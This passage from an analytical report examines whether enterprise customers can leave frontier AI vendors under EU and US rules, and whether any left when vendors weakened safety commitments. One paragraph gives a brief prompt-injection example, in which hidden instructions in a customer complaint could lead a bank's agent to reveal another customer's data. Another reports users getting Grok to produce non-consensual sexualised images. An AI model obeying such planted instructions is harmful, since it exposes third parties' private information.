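| Prompts | Yes | May need rewriting |
| Logs of requests and answers | Yes, if the vendor still has them | Useful as test cases |
| Examples used for fine-tuning | Yes | Can train a new fine-tune |
| Fine-tuned weights | Almost certainly not | None |
| Agent instructions, tool descriptions and settings | Yes, if they are the customer's own | Need adapting to the new model |
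| The vendor's own harness | No | None |
| Embeddings | Probably | None without the same embedding model |

Fine-tuned weights, the numbers inside a model that training has adjusted, are the most likely to cause a dispute. The customer could argue that its examples helped produce them. But they are a modified version of the vendor's own model, which is probably the vendor's most valuable trade secret, and the Act doesn't require vendors to hand over trade secrets. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, which a vendor might be more willing to release. But the file would work only with the model it was made for, so a customer moving to another vendor would lose little by leaving it behind.

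Logs are more useful because a customer can turn them into an evaluation suite. But the right to export logs doesn't appear to oblige the vendor to keep them, so a customer that has asked for its chats to be deleted quickly, perhaps for privacy, may have nothing left to export. Customers should keep their own copies of whatever they can lawfully store, which also means they won't depend on the vendor's help during a dispute.

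### Amendments and the cloud investigation

The EU may soon loosen some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exemptions for smaller providers and custom-made services as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the exemption for custom-made services would apply only to contracts signed before 12 September 2025. That exemption would not cover basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges would still apply.

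The EU's institutions disagree about whether to allow the exemptions. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that draft opinions for two committees of the European Parliament would delete them, partly because providers might relabel standard products as custom-made. A June draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would explicitly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. None of this is law yet. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027.

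Simmons & Simmons expect the exemptions to leave a substantial share of existing contracts outside the full switching rules, while Greenberg Traurig call them "rather narrow". Greenberg Traurig's view seems right for frontier AI, because the largest vendors are not small companies and models change so fast that few contracts from before September 2025 are likely to run for many more years. The exemptions could matter more to a customer that gets its model through a small software company.

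The Commission is also examining how to apply the Digital Markets Act to cloud computing. That law places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are already gatekeepers for other services. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Commission scheduled expert discussions for 1 July 2026 on how well cloud services work together, what they cost and what their contracts require. It plans to publish a final report by May 2027.

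If the Commission extended gatekeeper duties to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, a customer that buys Claude or an OpenAI model through one of them might be able to leave that cloud company more easily. That would reduce the risk that buying through a marketplace makes the cloud company harder to leave than the model vendor. The duties would help a customer that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI much less.

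### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies manage money and technology, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, on 3 April 2025. To limit lock-in, the memorandum requires AI contracts to include terms that reduce the risk of switching vendors becoming too expensive. These terms can vary and include, for example, transferring the vendor's knowledge to the agency, making data and models portable, giving the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and making pricing clear.

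These terms could give an agency more than the Data Act gives a European customer. For example, an agency's fine-tune might count as a model produced under the contract, so the agency could ask for its weights. But M-25-22 instructs agencies, and a vendor owes only what it agrees to in the contract. A vendor that won't release any part of its frontier model can refuse the term or decline to bid, and an agency that badly wants the model may drop the term.

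The rules on testing may do more to help an agency leave. An agency that evaluates a system independently must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the system's real work, and the vendor should not be able to see it. A customer needs much the same data to judge a second vendor's model. Contracts must also describe how the vendor tests and validates its system, and must not stop agencies from sharing the results internally. If the description is detailed enough, an agency has a better chance of noticing that the vendor has shortened its tests.

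OMB also suggests that agencies favour vendors that don't use minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts, which discourage customers from trying a second vendor. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on the format of its data, how long it will have access and how to transfer what it needs.

The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew after that date. It doesn't bind private companies, and it excludes intelligence agencies and AI acquired for national security systems. It therefore wouldn't have covered the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks. It also wouldn't cover common commercial software with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency's staff could come to depend on such an assistant without anyone having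 negotiated a way out.

### A bank that wants to leave

Suppose an EU bank sorts customer complaints and drafts replies using a hosted model that it has fine-tuned on 20,000 old complaints. In early 2027 the vendor withdraws a public promise to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and the bank decides to leave.

The bank's position depends heavily on whether it decided, before signing, that handling complaints is a critical or important function. If it did, it should already have an exit plan, a possible replacement and a contract with an adequate transition period. If not, DORA still gives it the right to end the contract and get its data back, but doesn't require a tested alternative.

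If the Data Act covers the service, the bank can give notice on 1 March 2027 and begin the transition by 1 May. The standard 30-day transition would end on 31 May, but the bank can extend it to the end of August and retrieve its data until the end of September. It pays normal fees while the service continues, but no switching charge. It can take its prompts, the original complaints, the agent's settings and any logs the vendor has kept.

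The bank must do the rebuilding, testing and retraining itself. It remains fully responsible under DORA throughout the move, so it can't blame the new model if complaints go unanswered.

The law can make a vendor hand over data and give the customer time to switch, but it can't make a second model behave like the first. The Data Act provides for future technical standards on how services behave as well as the formats they use. Such a standard could make two vendors accept the same request, and perhaps return answers in the same structure, but it probably couldn't make two separately trained models classify the same complaints as urgent.

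If the vendor's service disappeared overnight, as Fable 5 did, the bank would have to rely on the contingency measures that DORA requires for critical functions.

### Safety conduct as grounds for termination

The bank in this example can leave under the Data Act but may owe a penalty. It is much less certain that the bank can also use the termination rights that DORA requires. A public promise is not necessarily part of the contract, so withdrawing it may not be a breach. If no law required the tests, the vendor has not broken the law either. A model that might help someone make a weapon can still sort complaints well, so the bank would struggle to show that its service was likely to change.

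The answer would be different if the vendor had stopped testing whether hidden instructions could manipulate its model. A customer could put such instructions in a complaint and perhaps get the agent to reveal another customer's details. That threatens the bank's data and is the kind of technology risk DORA covers. The termination rights are therefore stronger when a vendor's poor safety conduct endangers the bank or its clients than when it mainly endangers people with no connection to either.

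A bank can close much of this gap by writing the vendor's safety commitments into the contract. A vendor that abandoned them would then be in breach, and DORA requires the contract to let the bank terminate if the breach is significant. The vendor may refuse these terms, particularly if the bank is a small customer. But DORA requires banks and suppliers to consider standard clauses that public authorities have developed for particular services. If an authority drafted a safety clause for frontier models, every EU bank could ask for the same terms without negotiating them alone. Banks with that clause and a tested exit could also threaten to leave together, because each would lose much less by leaving.

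## Whether customers left when AI vendors weakened safety commitments

The bank in that example wants to leave because its vendor has withdrawn a public safety promise. Anthropic's customers faced much the same situation on 24 February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The press covered the change widely, so customers could easily have learned of it.

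No company appears to have said publicly that it ended an enterprise contract over an AI developer's safety conduct. The Pentagon is the only large customer known to have left over safety terms, and it found them too strict. Other customers may have left without saying so, since business contracts are usually confidential and a company that lets one lapse has little reason to explain why. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each changed a disputed practice in 2026 after users or customers objected.

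### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if, for instance, a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the pause applied to deployment as well as development.

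Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explains that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It adds that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

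Critics could object that a promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company's business, and that it hurts most when competitors are moving fast. A company that drops its promise for that reason never offered much protection. Anthropic could reply that keeping a promise it expected to break would have misled people, and that it was better to admit this in advance. Both points seem partly right, but customers still lack the protection they thought they had.

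Anthropic promises less under its new policy, but customers can see more of what it does. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

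A termination right that applied if Anthropic "withdrew" its safety policy might not have covered the February change, because the company replaced the policy with a new version. Anthropic lists three more versions by the end of May. A customer would do better to attach a dated copy of the policy to its contract and name the commitments it cares about. It could easily prove that Anthropic had missed a risk report, but missing a goal would probably not be a breach.

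### Anthropic's sales after the change

Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that business customers spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time in Ramp's data, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

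These figures rule out a mass departure, but they are weak evidence about whether some customers left over safety. If customers worth 5% of second-quarter revenue had left over the February change, Anthropic's growth that quarter would have been 144% instead of 157%, and no one could have detected the loss from the growth figure alone.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This measure normally compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, so it can be high even when many customers have left. For example, if ten customers each spent $1 million last year, and five left while the other five now spend $18 million each, net revenue retention is 900%.

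The timing makes the sales figures even harder to interpret. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, and two days later Anthropic publicly refused to drop its two limits on military use. Some buyers may have disliked the new policy but admired the refusal, and others probably heard only about the refusal.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to competitors' better models and complaints about data retention, and mentions that seasonal demand may have contributed. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. None of these explanations involves the promise to pause.

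Customers also had little commercial reason to act on the change, because the promise mainly protected people outside the contract. An insurer that used Claude to sort claims got the same service after the change as before. Even if it cared a great deal about the change, it could have struggled to persuade its shareholders that a large migration was justified.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

Ordinary users reacted much faster when OpenAI announced, on 27 February of that week, its agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Many people who objected deleted ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) estimates that US uninstalls rose 295% from 27 to 28 February. From 28 February to 3 March, they averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days, so the extra uninstalls came to about eight ordinary days' worth.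 Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

It is hard to tell how many people left ChatGPT for good, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription and anyone can reinstall it later. The organisers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026) explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that this included people who had only shared messages about the boycott. The boycott was intense for at least a few days, but Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026. Even if all 1.5 million people had stopped using it, they would amount to about 0.15% of that number.

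Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the company would amend the agreement so that the government couldn't use its models for domestic surveillance of US citizens. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes him admitting that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". OpenAI's own staff had also objected, so the boycott was only part of the reason for the change. The company kept the contract, and adding a clause was a much smaller concession than cancelling the deal or delaying a model would have been.

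The boycotting users met most of the conditions for exit leverage better than business customers usually can. They learned of the deal from the news, and most had no harness or fine-tune to rebuild. The company that had just refused the Pentagon's terms offered a capable alternative in the same app store. Users also left together and in public, which mattered because losing any single subscription would have made little difference to OpenAI.

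But four days before people moved to Claude that Saturday, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Someone who objects mainly to surveillance might still reasonably prefer Anthropic. A vendor can become better than its competitors on one aspect of safety in the same week that it gets worse on another.

### Grok's buyers

xAI's Grok provides an uglier test. In early January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. By the middle of the month X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

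Those governments were acting as regulators. The US government, as a buyer, was instead moving to adopt xAI's models. On 12 January, during the scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks, and by June the department was testing xAI's models as replacements for Claude. No large business customer appears to have announced that it was dropping xAI over the images.

The failures of an image tool on a social network are weak evidence about a model that summarises intelligence reports, but they are stronger evidence about the company, since the same management decides how carefully to test both. The scandal fully met the first condition for leverage because the harmful images were public. Even so, xAI doesn't seem to have lost any major contract over it, and threats from regulators seem to explain the new restrictions better than fear of losing business customers does.

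### When large customers did push back

Large customers who wanted a safety measure loosened got Anthropic to change it in 2026. The dispute was over the 30-day data retention rule that came with Fable 5's release in June. Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years (Kanchwala, 2026, *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Within three days of the release, Microsoft barred its employees from using Fable 5, citing the risk to sensitive data (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*). Employees could still use Claude models that didn't have the retention rule.

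By September other large companies had also restricted which AI models their staff could use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Some feared vendors would train models on their intellectual property, although Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on enterprise customers' data by default.

That month Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes the replacement as automated monitoring on the customer's own cloud. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

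Customers probably caused this change. Anthropic had already admitted that it was losing business because of the rule, and it kept the monitoring but dropped what customers disliked. The change may have reduced safety only a little, depending on how well the new system catches misuse now that Anthropic no longer holds the records.

Microsoft applied this pressure without leaving Anthropic. It stopped using one model and kept the rest, so it gave up very little and made clear what it wanted. Customers who object to how a vendor tests a new model could do the same, but they would find it harder to agree on what to ask for. Every company wants to protect its own data, but many don't know how much testing a frontier model needs.

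Customers have also left for commercial reasons. Spellbook, the contract-drafting company whose head had said that falling back from Claude to another model would be disruptive, later moved much of its spending to OpenAI. Sacra, citing Forbes, says it did so after Anthropic entered Spellbook's market. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that the two companies wanted to reduce their employees' use of Claude by October to depend less on outside AI. These companies could evidently tolerate at least some of the disruption of moving when the reason was strong enough. Nothing suggests that safety was the reason, though this doesn't mean they don't care about it.

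### Whether a safer vendor exists

A customer that wanted to leave Anthropic over its promise to pause would have struggled to find a vendor with a firmer promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

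Published comparisons give customers some help in judging vendors' safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade the main developers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind received a C and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

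That index came out before the February change and before most of the models now on sale, so its grades are only background for a customer choosing a vendor today. The experts also rely heavily on what companies publish or tell them, so a vendor that tests carefully but says little could receive a lower grade than it deserves.

The grades are still useful for ruling vendors out. A customer that moved from a C+ vendor to a D vendor in protest would probably make things worse by its own standards. Moving between two vendors with the same grade may make sense if the customer cares about one issue on which the vendors clearly differ, such as military use. Leaving over the promise to pause would have achieved little even without switching costs, because the main competitors had the same fault.

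### How much one customer is worth to the vendor

Anthropic's prospectus shows that a few customers bring in a large share of its revenue. In 2025, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of sales, or about $550 million, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). From January to September 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, but the five largest together brought in about 25%. The table combines these figures with Sacra's for the year to September 2026 and adds the customer from the opening example. For the five largest customers, the table scales nine months of sales up to a full year.

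| Customers | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Average spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest | about 25% | $2.2 billion |
| All 11,900 that spend at least $100,000 (including the five) | 74% | $2.2 million |
| About 40 million smaller customers | 26% | $230 |
| The invented customer | 0.02% | $6 million |

The hypothetical customer spends nearly three times as much as the average large customer, but Anthropic would have to lose about 370 customers of that size to lose as much revenue as it gets from one of its five largest.

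A vendor weighs the profit it would lose if customers left against the cost of changing its conduct, so those customers' share of revenue isn't enough to predict its decision. Suppose customers want Anthropic to pause development, and a pause would cost it a tenth of one quarter's growth. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, so the pause would cost $540 million in sales, or $270 million in profit at the 50% margin assumed earlier. Each hypothetical customer is worth $6 million in profit over two years, so 45 of them would have to leave to match that loss. An average top-five customer is worth $2.2 billion over the same period, so its departure alone could outweigh the cost of the pause. But if the pause cost a whole quarter's growth, the lost profit would be $2.7 billion, more than even that customer is worth.

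Anthropic seems to think falling behind would hurt it far more than losing customers over safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. This may soon matter in practice, because the amended prospectus says the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated. A customer who threatened to leave unless Anthropic paused would be asking for something that Anthropic believes could put it out of business.

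The largest customers have more influence but not necessarily more interest in safety. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, relays some investors' guess that Anthropic's two biggest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though nobody has confirmed this. Both sell coding tools built on several vendors' models, so they can shift work between vendors more easily than most customers can. They are likely to do so for price, speed or quality, since that is what their own customers notice. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. These two companies have even more influence, but less reason to use it because they are investors in Anthropic.

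Some customers also bring in revenue that a careful vendor should perhaps refuse. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue from January to September, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Many of those breaches may have little to do with safety, but strict enforcement could still cost the company more than losing hundreds of safety-minded customers would.

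### Scarce computing capacity

Losing a customer hurts an AI vendor less when other buyers are waiting for the same computers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says computing capacity can limit Anthropic's sales and may force it to restrict usage or delay new customers. In the third quarter, the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it says costs significantly more than capacity it books for several years. If a customer left then, Anthropic could give that customer's capacity to someone else or rent less of the expensive short-term capacity.

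Customers who have little leverage from threatening to leave during a computing shortage could quickly gain much more if demand weakened. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under purchase commitments and leases in the year after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing. That is almost nine tenths of the $80 billion that Sacra estimated as its annualised revenue in October. Anthropic must pay much of the $69.8 billion whether or not customers use the computers, so once it has spare capacity, it will lose each departing customer's revenue and save little.

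Most of these customers are also free to leave. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*) that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion in remaining contracted revenue, equal to about two months of revenue at October's rate. A right to terminate over safety adds almost nothing for these customers or for those on Anthropic's standard terms.

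Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years and can't cancel. A safety clause would matter most in such a contract, and customers have leverage to ask for one because the vendor wants the commitment. A buyer that takes the discount without asking for the clause gives up its right to leave, possibly for less than that right is worth.

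### The moral case against paying two developers

Some people who worry about AI object to buying from a second developer. If a company thinks frontier models put the public at risk, it may seem odd for it to protect itself by paying two firms to build them. The money could also intensify the race between those firms. Anthropic cited its competitors' speed as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, so anything that helps a competitor keep up may give every developer another reason to weaken its commitments.

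Dual sourcing doesn't necessarily increase a customer's spending, since a company that splits a $6 million bill between two developers still pays $6 million. But it does keep the second developer closer to the first in the race. Investors also fund the race. Anthropic raised $65 billion from them in a single round in May 2026, nearly twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. But those investors were buying a share of future sales, so revenue still matters.

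Defenders of dual sourcing can argue that it lets a customer reward good conduct or punish bad. If a buyer shifts work towards the developer that publishes better safety tests, and tells both developers why, both have a commercial reason to compete on testing. A buyer with one supplier can only complain, and the supplier may know that the buyer can't leave.

A buyer can't easily claim that its money is too small to speed up the race between AI developers but large enough to reward safety. The best answer is probably that a buyer can make its reward public and conditional on safety. If a well-known bank moved its business because of a missing test report, other banks could copy it, and the effect on vendors might be much larger than the bank's own bill. A buyer that quietly split its work between two developers to get a better price would fund both without showing either that it cared about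 safety.

The objection applies more to splitting traffic than to keeping a standby. The hypothetical customer would pay a second developer $3 million a year if it split its work evenly. A tested standby would cost it $0.25 million, part of it for engineers' time, and would still let it threaten to move all its work. A customer worried about the race can therefore keep most of its exit leverage while paying the second developer very little.

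An open-weight standby can reduce those payments further, because a customer that runs the model on its own computers often pays the developer nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot makes strong candidates. Sacra notes that Cursor built one of its own models on a Moonshot open-weight model, and that American hosting companies offer Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 without keeping customers' data. But adopting such a model still helps its developer's reputation. It may also support a riskier way of releasing models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

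A company can also use less frontier AI. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, so a customer without a minimum commitment can cut its payments next month without ending its contract. The retailer, for instance, could answer questions about delivery dates with ordinary software and keep the model for harder chats. It would then have less to move if it later decided to leave, and it wouldn't be paying a second developer in the meantime. But the vendor would probably assume the retailer cut back because of price unless the retailer said otherwise.
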